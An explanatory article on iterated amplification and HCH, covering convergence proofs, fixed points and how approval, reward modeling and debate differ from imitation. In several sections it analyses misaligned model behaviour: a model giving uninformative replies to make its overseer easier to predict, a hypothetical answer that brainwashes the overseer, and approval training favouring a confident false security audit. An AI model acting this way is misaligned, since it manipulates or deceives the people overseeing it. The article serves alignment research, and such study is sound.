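# Imitative Amplification and HCH: What the Training Converges To and How Closely

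## What HCH is and how iterated amplification trains a model

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training an AI model to do work that no person could demonstrate or grade. A human answers questions with help from the current model, developers train the model on those answers, and the human repeats the process with the improved model. When the model learns by copying the human's assisted answers, the method is called imitative amplification. Its proponents argue that it moves the model towards HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. The argument matters for AI safety because HCH contains only people, and it may be easier to judge whether people would answer safely than whether an arbitrary neural network would.

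The ideas come largely from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In December 2014 he described an overseer who rates an AI agent's actions with the agent's own help, so that the overseer becomes more capable as the agent does. He defined HCH in January 2016. In October 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiments with the training method, carried out at OpenAI. Christiano republished the definition of HCH the following month. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguished imitative amplification from closely related methods and stated what it should converge to.

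### Where a training signal could come from

A machine learning system improves by using a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. For some tasks a program can supply the signal, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list is in order. For others a person can supply it, by labelling images or judging whether a simulated car drives well. Neither works for tasks such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot take in enough of the problem to demonstrate the right answer, or even to recognise it.

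One could judge an economic policy by several years of growth, but a model would learn very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. It is more common to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user satisfaction ratings as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model trained hard to raise the ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

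Iterated amplification rests on a different assumption, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sets out in two parts: a person who cannot do a large task can still identify the smaller pieces that make it up, and can do very small pieces unaided. For example, nobody can secure a large network alone, but a person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact, and can judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. If both parts of the assumption hold, many small human judgements can be combined into a training signal for the large task.

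Whether important real tasks can be divided this way is an open empirical question, and the 2018 experiments did not test it. They used five toy problems, on topics such as permutations and graphs, and a hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, divided them.

### HCH

Christiano defines HCH using a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine. Consulting it therefore amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh who also has a machine. The name refers to itself, as the definition does, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

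HCH's answer to a question is what the human writes after reading the question and asking HCH any number of subquestions. Every copy of the human has the same knowledge, skills and limit on thinking time, perhaps an hour or a day. If HCH can do more than the human alone, it is because of the number of copies and how they divide the work.

Suppose that someone asks HCH whether an attacker could break into a company's network. Hugh cannot inspect the whole network in a day, so he splits the question in two:

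```
Could an attacker break into this network?
├── Could an attacker get in through the servers?
│   └── Is this line in the server log suspicious?
└── Could an attacker get in through the routers?
```

Each line of the diagram has its own copy of Hugh. The copy with the router question looks at the routers and answers without help. The copy with the server question finds an odd entry in a log and asks another copy about it. The answers then go back up the tree. The Hugh at the top reads the two replies, considers whether a weakness in the routers would make a weakness in the servers worse, and writes the final answer without ever seeing the log. This question has depth 2 because it takes two levels of consultation below the top Hugh for every branch to end in an answer given without help. A question that Hugh answers on his own has depth 0.

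The chain of consultation has to stop somewhere, but nothing in the definition makes it stop. If Hugh passed each question on unchanged, every copy would do the same and none would ever answer it. It is more useful for Hugh to answer whatever he can alone and otherwise ask only smaller questions than the one he received. HCH's behavior therefore depends on the human's policy as well as on how clever the human is.

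Small versions of the tree are possible with real people. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up cognitive work, considers such bounded versions. An algorithm receives a task and a number n, and must produce a solution with at most n calls to a human worker, who has 15 minutes for each. But if every person asks ten subquestions, a tree of ten levels needs more than a billion people. Christiano later described a "strong HCH", in which the copies can also hold conversations and direct one another to other copies. HCH here means the simple version, in which each subquestion gets a single answer.

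### One round of amplification and distillation

In training, a model takes the place of the copies of Hugh. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the same procedure, where H is the human and X is the model.

1. The developers draw a question Q from the training distribution, that is, from the questions they have chosen to train on, each with its own frequency.
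2. The human reads Q and writes a subquestion. M answers it. After seeing the answer the human writes another subquestion, and this continues up to a fixed number of times.
3. The human combines the subanswers into an answer A.
4. The developers collect many such pairs of Q and A, and train M to produce A when it receives Q alone.

The first three steps are the amplification. The human and the model together are slower than the model alone, but they should give better answers. The fourth step is the distillation, which trains a single fast model to give those better answers. The human then uses the updated M as an assistant in the next round.

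At the start M answers at random, so its subanswers are useless and the human can answer only questions that need no help. M learns to copy those simple answers. The human can then use M for simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which M learns to answer in the next round. The human divides each question only once per round, but M's subanswers draw on what it learned from earlier divisions.

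One of the toy problems from 2018 lends itself to a worked example. Take a permutation σ, a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number in that range, with no two numbers going to the same place. The question is where a number x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σ<sup>k</sup>(x). Suppose that the "human" can look up one application and no more, but knows that a question about k steps splits into two questions about half as many:

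σ<sup>k</sup>(x) = σ<sup>k/2</sup>(σ<sup>k/2</sup>(x)).

In the first round, M learns the answers for k = 1. In the second, the human asks M where x goes, receives y, and asks where y goes. This gives the answer for k = 2, which M then learns. If M learns everything without error, the next rounds bring it to k = 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so it covers the whole range of doublings after seven rounds. HCH would need a tree of 127 questions, 64 of them single look-ups, to work out the k = 64 case, which the trained model answers directly.

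In practice, Christiano and colleagues ran the steps in parallel, so M kept changing, and so did the answers it was learning from. To reduce the human's work, they also trained a second model to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how the human would combine the replies, and used it to produce most of the training data. This second model has an easier job than M because it only has to divide questions and combine answers, and they expected it to need far fewer examples. Hubinger mentions a similar shortcut, in which M itself sometimes takes the human's place. Both methods save a great deal of human labour, but M then learns from an imitation of the human and picks up any errors in that imitation.

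Step 4 above trains by imitation. The main alternative is to train by approval, where M proposes an answer, the human rates it with M's help, and the developers train M to maximise the rating. Approval is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. But Hubinger points out that approval-based amplification does not in general lead to HCH, so the choice between imitation and approval determines whether HCH is a relevant comparison.

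### HCH, the amplified system and the distilled model

HCH, the amplified system Amp(M) and the distilled model M are easy to confuse because "a human with a lot of help" loosely describes each of them.

Nobody could build HCH in full, because it would take an unlimited number of perfect copies of a person. So nobody can collect HCH's answers and train on them directly. HCH is a definition that is useful as a target, much as an infinite sum is useful to someone who can add up only finitely many terms.

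The training data come from Amp(M), which does exist during training. It consists of one human (or a stand-in) and one or more copies of the current model, with a single level of consultation between them. It is too slow and expensive to be the finished product.

Training produces M, a single neural network that takes a question and returns an answer, with no human or tree inside it. The division into subquestions is used only to generate training data, and M may reach its answers in a completely different way, for instance by heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together.

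Imitation training compares only answers, so M is free to compute them differently from HCH. This makes it difficult to carry a safety argument over from HCH to M, because the usual reason for trusting HCH is that people do all the thinking in it. M could agree with HCH on every question that anyone has checked, yet compute its answers by a process that goes badly wrong on other questions.

The distinction also matters for how capable M might be. Each person in HCH has ordinary human abilities, but the tree as a whole might exceed them. If M imitates HCH well, it imitates the whole tree, so it could be far more capable than the person whose answers it began by copying.

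### The claim that training approaches HCH

The central claim about imitative amplification is that it converges to HCH. Because the method trains M to imitate Amp(M), Hubinger writes, "it limits to the fixed point of the Amp operator". A fixed point is a model that amplification leaves unchanged, so M = Amp(M), and a human who can consult the model gives the same answers as the model alone. HCH is a fixed point by definition, since a human consulting HCH is HCH.

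Hubinger adds in a footnote that the claim holds only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Every actual training run falls short, so a developer can say at most that a real model approximates HCH.

Assessing that statement requires knowing whether the loop has HCH as its limit, which is a mathematical question about what happens when the human and the model repeat it many times. It also requires knowing what "approximates" means. A model might give the same answer as HCH to 999 questions in 1,000 and still fail on all the ones that matter, if those are rare in training, so a single accuracy figure may be a poor measure of whether the model is usefully close to HCH. The safety claim that the comparison is supposed to support must also be stated exactly, because even a model that is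 close to HCH by some agreed measure inherits only the safety properties that hold despite the remaining differences.

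## Writing down the training loop and finding its fixed point

The mathematics of imitative amplification is simplest when each round finishes before the next begins and distillation is perfect, so that the new model gives exactly the answers that the human gave with the old model's help. Write M<sub>0</sub> for the first model and M<sub>n</sub> for the model after n rounds. The training loop is then

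M<sub>n+1</sub> = Amp(M<sub>n</sub>).

M<sub>0</sub> can be anything, including a network that answers at random. HCH is a fixed point of the loop, but that alone does not show that training reaches it, because a loop can fail to reach any fixed point, or can have several and reach one other than HCH.

### A proof for questions of finite depth

For many questions, the loop reaches HCH. If a question has depth d, then M<sub>d+1</sub> and every later model give HCH's answer to it, whatever M<sub>0</sub> was. The proof is by strong induction on d, starting from d = 0.

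The human answers a question of depth 0 without help, so Amp(M) gives the same answer as HCH for every M. The model therefore gives that answer after one round and after every later round.

Now suppose that the claim holds for every question of depth d or less, and take a question Q of depth d+1. In round d+2 the human consults M<sub>d+1</sub>. So far the human has read only Q, so the first subquestion is the same one that the human in HCH would ask. Its depth is at most d, so M<sub>d+1</sub> gives HCH's answer to it. The human has now seen what the human in HCH would have seen, and so asks the same second subquestion. The same holds for each later subquestion and for the final answer. M<sub>d+2</sub> copies that answer, and the same reasoning applies to all later rounds.

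It follows that every fixed point agrees with HCH on all questions of finite depth. If training starts at a fixed point, the loop leaves it unchanged. But after d+1 rounds the result must agree with HCH on every question of depth d, so the starting point must already have agreed.

The proof also shows that if no question has a depth greater than D, the loop reaches HCH after D+1 rounds and stays there. In a comment on Christiano's LessWrong repost of the definition of HCH, a reader wrote down a similar recursion. It starts from a prediction of the human's unaided answer and defines HCH as the limit of the sequence. Reaching that limit would take infinitely many training steps, but a developer needs it only if there is no maximum depth.

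### The proof at work on permutations

The permutation problem makes the rounds easy to follow. In the version that Christiano and colleagues used in their 2018 experiments, the human can look up σ(x) directly and receives the correct value without going through the model. For higher powers, the human halves the exponent as before, and adds one look-up if the exponent is odd:

σ<sup>2k</sup>(x) = σ<sup>k</sup>(σ<sup>k</sup>(x))

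σ<sup>2k+1</sup>(x) = σ(σ<sup>k</sup>(σ<sup>k</sup>(x)))

For the second and third powers, k is 1, so look-ups are enough and the depth is 0. Each doubling of the exponent adds one level of consultation.

| Round | Depth of the questions it settles | Powers it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 to 31 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 to 63 |

This takes one round fewer than the simplified version in the previous section, where the human could make only one look-up and so needed help even with σ<sup>2</sup>(x).

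To compute σ<sup>13</sup>(x), the human needs σ<sup>6</sup> twice and one look-up. In round 1 the human asks the untrained model for σ<sup>6</sup>(x), then for σ<sup>6</sup> of the number it returns. Both replies are random, so the human writes down a wrong answer, which M<sub>1</sub> learns. But M<sub>1</sub> also learns σ<sup>3</sup> correctly for every starting number, because the human can compute it without help. In round 2 the human combines two answers about σ<sup>3</sup> and gets σ<sup>6</sup> right, but still gets σ<sup>13</sup> wrong. In round 3 the model's answers about σ<sup>6</sup> are right, so the human gets σ<sup>13</sup> right too.

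The model's early wrong answers disappear without anyone pointing them out, because the human works out every answer afresh in each round and correct answers spread upward from the questions that need no help. For the 63rd power, HCH would use a tree of 31 people, 16 of them at the bottom, but training needs only five rounds because the number of rounds depends on the tree's height, not its size.

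### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes perfect copying, which Hubinger requires on every possible input. A small table could hold the answers to all 3,968 questions about the powers from 2 to 63 of one permutation of 64 numbers. But there are about 10<sup>89</sup> such permutations, so even in this toy problem the model has to generalise from a tiny sample.

Hubinger's condition is stronger than necessary for a single question. The induction uses the model's answers only to the questions in that question's tree, so a mistake elsewhere doesn't affect the result. But developers rarely know in advance which questions people will ask, and each question has its own tree. The effect of approximate copying depends on how one measures closeness, which is covered in the section on measures.

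The human's policy must also stay fixed, so that the same question followed by the same replies leads to the same next step in every round. Real people learn, get tired and change their minds about how far to trust an assistant. Suppose that in the network example, the security analyst learns in round 3 to recognise a new kind of suspicious log entry. The model's answers about log entries improve after round 3, its answers about the servers after round 4 and its answer about the whole network after round 5. If the analyst's policy then stays the same, training still reaches HCH for the new policy, because the proof works from any starting model. If the policy keeps changing, the answer to a deep question mixes the analyst's current judgement with their judgement from several rounds ago, and it need not match HCH for either policy.

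A person may also answer the same question differently on different days without having learned anything. HCH's answer is then a probability distribution, and the model has to reproduce the whole distribution. A model that always gives the most common answer could lead the next human to ask some subquestions more often than HCH would, and never to ask others that HCH sometimes asks.

Finally, the question must have finite depth. Without it the loop can behave in several quite different ways.

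### Questions that the human passes on

Suppose the human passes every question to the model unchanged and repeats its reply. Amp(M) then equals M for every M, so every model is a fixed point, including one that answers "purple" to everything. The definition of HCH does not specify which one. With perfect distillation, training leaves the initial model unchanged.

A real model trained on its own outputs comes close to this case. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a small set of examples to give them traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. In each later cycle of their imitation experiments, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on text sampled from the previous cycle's model. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

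The traits mostly persisted or faded. Given enough data, a mystical and effusive tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. With little data, the results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it fell to nearly zero by the sixth cycle. A trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents. Traits grew reliably when the researchers used preference training instead of imitation, continuing to train the same model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's.

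M = Amp(M) predicts the persistence. The fading probably comes from imperfect distillation. Each cycle started again from the original model, and a few dozen examples may not have been enough to make it fully match its predecessor, so the original behavior gradually returned. If so, when every model is a fixed point, details such as the amount of data and the starting weights determine where training ends up.

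Asking the same question again can still be useful if the human does something with the reply. One of the 2018 tasks was to find the shortest route between two points in a network. When asked for the first step from x to y, the hand-written "human" first asked the model that same question. It then obtained a second candidate, sometimes a random neighbour of x, asked the model about the distances and kept the closer candidate. The question never gets smaller, so the induction does not cover this case. But the human could check directly whether two points were adjacent, and correct distances could spread from adjacent points to those farther apart. Training on this task succeeded, so finite depth is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

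### Answers that alternate

Suppose the human asks the machine a yes-or-no question and reports the opposite of its reply. If M<sub>0</sub> answers yes, then M<sub>1</sub> answers no and M<sub>2</sub> answers yes. The answers alternate forever, so no model that gives a definite answer is a fixed point.

In general, a loop that does not converge ends up in a cycle of this kind. If questions and answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many ways to assign one answer to every question. A loop that runs long enough must therefore return to an assignment it has already produced, and from then on it repeats. The cycle may have length one, which makes it a fixed point, or it may be longer. Throughout the cycle, the answers to questions of finite depth match HCH's, so only the answers to other questions can change.

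A common way to damp such swings is to mix old and new models. Let p<sub>n</sub> be the probability that M<sub>n</sub> answers yes. Suppose that a share α of the training answers comes from Amp(M<sub>n</sub>) and the rest from M<sub>n</sub> itself. If the human always reverses the reply,

p<sub>n+1</sub> = (1 − α)p<sub>n</sub> + α(1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p<sub>n+1</sub> − ½ = (1 − 2α)(p<sub>n</sub> − ½).

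With α = 1 there is no mixing, and the difference from one half changes sign every round without shrinking. With α = ¼ the difference halves each round, so a model that starts by always answering yes goes on to answer yes 75%, 62.5% and then 56.25% of the time, approaching 50%. Any α strictly between 0 and 1 also converges to 50%. The resulting model is a fixed point, but it answers yes or no at random with equal probability.

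Mixing does not change which models are fixed points. If M = Amp(M), mixing the two gives M again, and if they differ, any mixture with α above zero differs from M. Mixing can stop the loop from cycling, but it cannot remove a bad fixed point or help when the human just repeats the machine's reply. It also slows down easy cases, so a question of depth 0 no longer becomes right in one round. With α = ½, about one answer in a thousand still comes from the first model after ten rounds.

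The 2018 experiments used something similar. When the human consulted the model, Christiano and colleagues supplied an average of the model's recent versions over about 1,000 training batches. In early tests, they found that this made training more stable without slowing it much. They averaged the network's weights rather than its answers, so the formula above describes their method only loosely.

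### A loop that settles without finite depth

The examples of repeating and reversing are two extremes of a more general case. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is yes, and that the human consults the machine by asking the same question. Let f be the chance that the human corrects a wrong reply and b the chance that the human spoils a right one. If c<sub>n</sub> is the chance that M<sub>n</sub> answers correctly, then

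c<sub>n+1</sub> − c* = (1 − f − b)(c<sub>n</sub> − c*), where c* = f/(f + b).

A human who reverses every reply has f = b = 1, which makes the factor −1 and produces the endless alternation. A human who repeats every reply has f = b = 0, which makes the factor 1, so training changes nothing and c* has no definite value. In every case between these extremes, training converges to c*.

In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this recurrence to analyse a loop in which a language model solves a mathematics problem, reads its own solution and solves the problem again. They then train the model to produce on its first attempt what it would have produced on a later one. The teacher is a frozen copy of the initial model, so it takes the place of a human whose policy never changes.

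They prove by induction that after n rounds of idealised training, the model's first attempt has the same probability distribution as the initial model's attempt n+1. The same problem comes back at every step, so there is no finite depth. The loop still has exactly one fixed point, and reaches it from any start, if the chain of attempts mixes. Mixing means that there is some number of further attempts after which any two starting solutions lead to distributions that at least partly overlap. Repeating and reversing both break this condition, because the first answer then determines the final one, however long the chain.

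Their measurements also show that convergence does not guarantee correctness. Before any of this training, the model Qwen3-4B made repeated attempts at competition problems, and at each step it corrected 3.8% of wrong solutions and spoiled 2.0% of right ones. These rates imply a limit of about 65% correct, where corrections and new mistakes balance, and the measured accuracy after ten further attempts was 64%. When Wu and colleagues instead showed the model a solution to a different problem, it corrected 14.4% and spoiled 13.8%. Higher rates mean faster convergence, but the limit was just under 50%.

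The proof assumes exact updates, whereas the actual training uses approximations. No person is in the loop either, so the fixed point is what the initial model would converge to after endless attempts, rather than HCH. Mathematically, the proof still shows that a policy that never makes questions smaller can have a unique limit, if the consulted answer influences the next one weakly enough.

### Which fixed point training selects

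When several fixed points exist, the one that training reaches can depend on the starting model. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study predictions that influence the events they predict. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If an announced probability p leads to an actual probability f(p), the forecast is accurate only when p = f(p). This has the same form as M = Amp(M), with the newspaper's readers in place of the human who consults the model.

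They give a formula for f with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper starts with some forecast and repeatedly replaces it with the probability that the forecast produced. The forecasts converge to 10% from any start below 60%, and to 90% from any start above it. The fixed point at 60% is unstable, so the process stays there only if it starts exactly there. Near 10% and 90%, the slope of f is small enough that a small change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the result, so errors shrink. Near 60%, the slope is about 1.2, so errors grow.

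Treutlein and Hudson state the general rule in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Repetition converges to a nearby fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1. If the slope's absolute value is everywhere below some fixed bound less than 1, there is only one fixed point, and repetition converges to it from any starting point. Otherwise the result depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure.

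The worry with HCH is that it could have a fixed point no sensible person would choose. In the comments on Christiano's definition, a reader called cousin_it suggested a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into giving the same answer. If the machine gives this answer to every question, and the human always consults the machine, the human gives it to every question too, so the arrangement is a fixed point. Christiano replied that specifying the human does not specify HCH uniquely when the chain of questions never ends. If a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and he would not count on a training method to find the right one by itself.

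A random first model is very unlikely to give the universal answer to every question, but the loop might still move to that bad fixed point. Suppose that the first model gives the answer to one question in a thousand, that the human always asks ten subquestions, and that reading the answer once is enough to make the human repeat it. The human then sees it in about 1% of cases, so the next model gives it about 1% of the time. In the following rounds the share rises to about 10%, then 63%, then more than 99.9%.

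On questions of finite depth, the universal answer disappears instead. The human answers the questions at the bottom without reading any reply, so the first round removes it there, the second round removes it one level up, and so on. This again assumes a fixed policy, so that the human starts fresh on every question. But a real person brainwashed by one reply might answer the next thousand questions badly, including the easy ones.

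A developer can rule out bad fixed points by giving each question a budget and requiring every subquestion to have a smaller one, with the human answering alone when the budget reaches zero. This makes every question finite, so the induction applies to all of them. However, the budget does not make the policy sensible. A human who says yes when alone and otherwise reverses the reply they receive would say yes with a budget of 0, no with 1 and yes with 2. HCH would be uniquely defined, but its answer would depend on whether the developer picked an odd or even budget.

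Another way is to stop the consultation at random, by making the human who receives a question answer it alone with some fixed probability. If the human only passes questions on, any probability above zero is enough, and the loop converges to that person's unaided answer. Larger trees need much more frequent stopping. If the human would otherwise ask ten subquestions every time, the tree is certain to end only if the human answers alone at least nine times in ten, which removes most of the benefit of consultation.

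### Holding the target still

So far the model has only copied answers that the human had already given. In practice, the human consults the same model that developers are training, so there are two ways to define the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

In the first, developers freeze a copy of the current model, M<sub>old</sub>, for the human to consult. They train M to reduce its distance from Amp(M<sub>old</sub>), then replace M<sub>old</sub> with the improved M and repeat. The target stays fixed during each update, so M can reduce its loss only by moving closer to it. In the second, the target is Amp(M), and training also takes account of how a change in M would change the human's answers. M can then also reduce its loss by moving the target closer to itself. Developers can't differentiate through a real person, but they can differentiate through a neural network that stands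 in for one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm could discover the same shortcut by trial and error.

Hubinger notes that a model that chooses its outputs for their consequences might take the shortcut of giving simpler and less useful answers, because they make the human who consults it easier to predict. Suppose a detailed reply about a company's servers leads the human to write any of a thousand equally likely reports. Even a perfect imitator can give each report a probability of only one in a thousand, so its loss is high. If the model replies only "nothing unusual", and the human then always writes "no problems found", the imitator can predict this with certainty and its loss falls to zero, although the servers are no safer.

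The effect does not need such extreme replies. Suppose that a human who hears the machine's probability p for yes gives it a weight of 40%, gives a personal estimate of 60% the rest of the weight, and answers yes with the resulting probability:

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p.

If the target stays still, each round replaces p with f(p). Starting from zero, the model moves to 36%, 50.4%, 56.2% and so on towards 60%, the only fixed point. At 60% the model predicts the human correctly, but its average squared error is still 0.24 because the human's answer remains partly random.

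Now suppose the model takes into account its influence on the human's answer. Its average squared error as a function of p is 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36, which is smallest at p = 80%. The human then answers yes 68% of the time. The prediction is off by 12 percentage points, but the average squared error falls to 0.232 because the human has become more predictable. The model neither gives HCH's answer nor accurately predicts the human's, and further training on the same loss would not change this.

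A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. For every such rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct situations with a single fixed point in which some other prediction scores better. They also show that when they draw the relation between prediction and outcome at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where some outcome has a probability of exactly zero or one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

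They also prove that the error is small when the prediction has little influence. For yes-or-no predictions with limited influence, they can design scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes. This is impossible with three or more outcomes, so the method is of little use for a model that writes its answers in ordinary language.

Holding the target constant removes the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson prove that a prediction is a fixed point exactly when it is the best response to the beliefs it produces, with those beliefs held constant. So if this training settles on a prediction, that prediction is accurate. However, the training is not guaranteed to settle, or to reach a good fixed point when there are several.

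Developers can also bring the influence back by accident. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over learning algorithms that ranks each one by its total loss over a training episode. The search would favour an algorithm that made its own targets easier, even if every update held the target fixed. Running imitative amplification many times and keeping the run with the lowest final loss would apply a similar selection. A low loss could then mean either that the model copies the human well or that the human has become easy to copy.

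## Checking whether a variant of amplification aims at HCH

Several training methods differ from imitative amplification only in what the new model learns from the human. The human still consults a model, and the process still repeats in rounds. The limit of such a method can be as well defined as HCH but differ from it, so evidence that a training run is converging does not show that it is converging to HCH.

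### Unrolling the training

Hubinger works out what a method aims at by expanding its training over time. He replaces the latest model with a description of what training makes it do. That description mentions the model from the round before, so he replaces that model in the same way, and continues down to M<sub>0</sub>. This produces a tree with the newest models at the top and the oldest at the bottom. The method aims at HCH if, as the tree grows deeper, it contains only humans answering questions.

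With imitation, M<sub>3</sub> answers as a human consulting M<sub>2</sub> would, M<sub>2</sub> answers as a human consulting M<sub>1</sub> would, and so on. Substituting these descriptions into one another replaces every model except M<sub>0</sub> with a human. After enough rounds, M<sub>0</sub> is so deep that answering a question of any given finite depth never involves consulting it.

With approval, M<sub>3</sub> gives whichever answer gets the highest rating from a human consulting M<sub>2</sub>. This description does not remove M<sub>3</sub>, because something still has to find the highest-rated answer, and no human in the tree does that. The same happens at every level:

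```
M3 gives the answer that gets the highest rating from
└── a human consulting M2, which gives the answers that get the highest rating from
    └── a human consulting M1, which gives the answers that get the highest rating from
        └── a human consulting M0
```

In the limit, the tree has alternating layers of humans and models, and each model maximises the approval it gets from the part of the tree below it.

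This limit differs from "the answer that HCH would rate highest" in who helps the human with the rating. Suppose the human is rating a security report and asks, "What is wrong with this report?" If HCH did the rating, a copy of the human would look for faults and list them. In the approval tree, a model instead gives the reply that would get the highest rating, which may be a fluent assurance that the report is sound. The rating at the top of the tree then depends on replies lower down that were selected for high ratings.

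The convergence proof for questions of finite depth also works for approval, with small changes. If the human can rate every possible answer to a question within a fixed number of levels of consultation, and a fixed rule breaks ties, the loop settles on the same answer for any M<sub>0</sub>. So a developer who sees the answers stop changing between rounds cannot tell from this which of the two limits the model has reached.

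### One question with three possible answers

Suppose that the question is again whether an attacker could break into a company's network, and that there are three candidate answers:

- After consulting the model, the human would usually write that an odd log entry needs investigating. The human rates this answer 6 out of 10.
- A better answer points out a router that still has its factory password. The human would seldom think of this but can see its value, and rates it 7.
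- A false answer declares the network secure and backs this up with a long, confident audit. The human finds it convincing and rates it 9.

Imitation selects the answer rated 6. Ratings play no part, so the model gains nothing by being persuasive. But it also won't give the better answer unless the human starts writing it, perhaps because a later model offers a more useful subanswer about the routers.

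Approval selects the answer rated 9. Without the false answer it would select the one rated 7, which imitation passes over.

### Learned rewards and debate

Recursive reward modeling places a reward model between the human and the main model. The human gives feedback on what the main model does, the reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the main model learns by trial and error to earn a high predicted reward. In the next round, the human consults the improved main model when giving feedback. Unrolling this training gives a tree of the same shape as the approval variant's, with layers of humans and layers of models that maximise a learned reward. Hubinger adds that nobody knows exactly what even one round of reward modeling converges to, so each link in the tree stands for an idealized process.

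If the feedback covers a single answer and the reward model is perfectly accurate, the false audit wins, as it does with approval. But the feedback can also cover a whole sequence of actions and their results. If the human waits a week before giving feedback, and an attacker gets in through the router in that time, the audit's score might fall from 9 to 1 and the router answer would win. So the limit depends on how much the human sees before giving feedback. The limit is not HCH in either case, because a model is still searching for whatever gets the highest reward.

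In debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The first debater chooses which answer to defend, and developers take that choice as the system's answer. In the limit, the first debater chooses the answer most likely to win under optimal play. If the opponent can point to the factory password in one sentence, the false audit might win only 30% of its debates, the log entry 60% and the router 80%, so the first debater defends the router answer. If the flaw instead takes an hour to explain and the judge has ten minutes, the audit may win.

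Whether honest answers win in general is an open question. It depends on the questions, the skill of the judges and the length of the debate. Hubinger suggests, for example, that arguments with many parts may be harder to defend whether or not they are true. Training a good imitation of HCH first and using it as the judge might improve the judging, but the limit would then be optimal play in a debate judged by HCH rather than HCH itself.

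### Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning

Developers can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In one of Hubinger's proposals, M learns to imitate Amp(M) and also earns a reward based on how well the human performs some task with M's help. The limit depends on the weights of the two objectives at the end of training. It is HCH if all the weight is on imitation, and whatever behavior earns the most reward if all the weight is on the reward.

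The three answers show what happens in between. Suppose that the reward is simply the human's rating, and that the human is not fully consistent, writing the log answer 90% of the time, the router answer 9% and the false audit 1%. Let h(A) be the human's probability of writing answer A, r(A) its rating and λ the weight on the rating. If the imitation objective penalises the KL divergence from the human, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the best model gives each answer with probability proportional to

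h(A) · e<sup>λr(A)</sup>.

| Weight on the rating (λ) | Log entry | Router | False audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | 12% | 72% |

A small weight barely changes a single answer, but the effect accumulates across the tree. If the human asks ten subquestions, each with a similar set of candidates, the chance of reading at least one persuasive falsehood is about 10% with λ = 0, 13% with λ = 0.1 and 80% with λ = 1.

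Setting the final weight to zero removes this tilt from the target, but earlier training can still affect the result. When a question lacks finite depth and the loop has several fixed points, an early phase of reward training can determine which one the later imitation phase reaches.

The rule about weights has an exception, because an extra objective does not change the limit if HCH already does as well on it as any model could. Hubinger relies on this when he adds a penalty for behavior that the amplified system judges catastrophic. The limit stays the same as long as some perfect imitator of HCH can convince the overseer that it is safe. Another of his proposals trains M to help the human predict a separate reinforcement-learning agent, which the developers later discard. If HCH could fully predict that agent and its environment, it would minimize both losses, and any lasting weight on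 imitation would be enough to make HCH the limit.

| Variant | Training signal | Limit | Is it HCH? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Match to the assisted human's answer | A tree of humans | Yes |
| Approval | The assisted human's rating | Humans alternating with models that maximise ratings | No |
| Recursive reward modeling | A learned prediction of the assisted human's feedback | Humans alternating with models that maximise learned rewards | No |
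| Debate | The judge's verdict | Optimal play before the judge | No |
| Imitation plus reward, ending on imitation | Both, with the reward's weight falling to zero | A tree of humans | Yes |
| Imitation plus reward, with a lasting weight on the reward | Both | A compromise between the two | Only if HCH already does best on the reward |

### Rating closeness instead of quality

Approval training might aim at HCH if the human wrote an answer before reading the model's, then rated how close the two are. Hubinger notes that this could recover HCH as the limit. In the network example, the human first writes the log answer. An exact copy might score 10 for closeness, the router answer 4 and the false audit 2, so the model learns to give the log answer.

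Hubinger nevertheless doubts that the repair would work, because the human still reads the model's answer before rating it, and this could change the rating they give. A persuasive audit might convince the human that it says what they really meant. Training favors the highest score, so even one answer that reliably scores 10 where an honest copy averages 9.8 would be enough to move the limit away from HCH.

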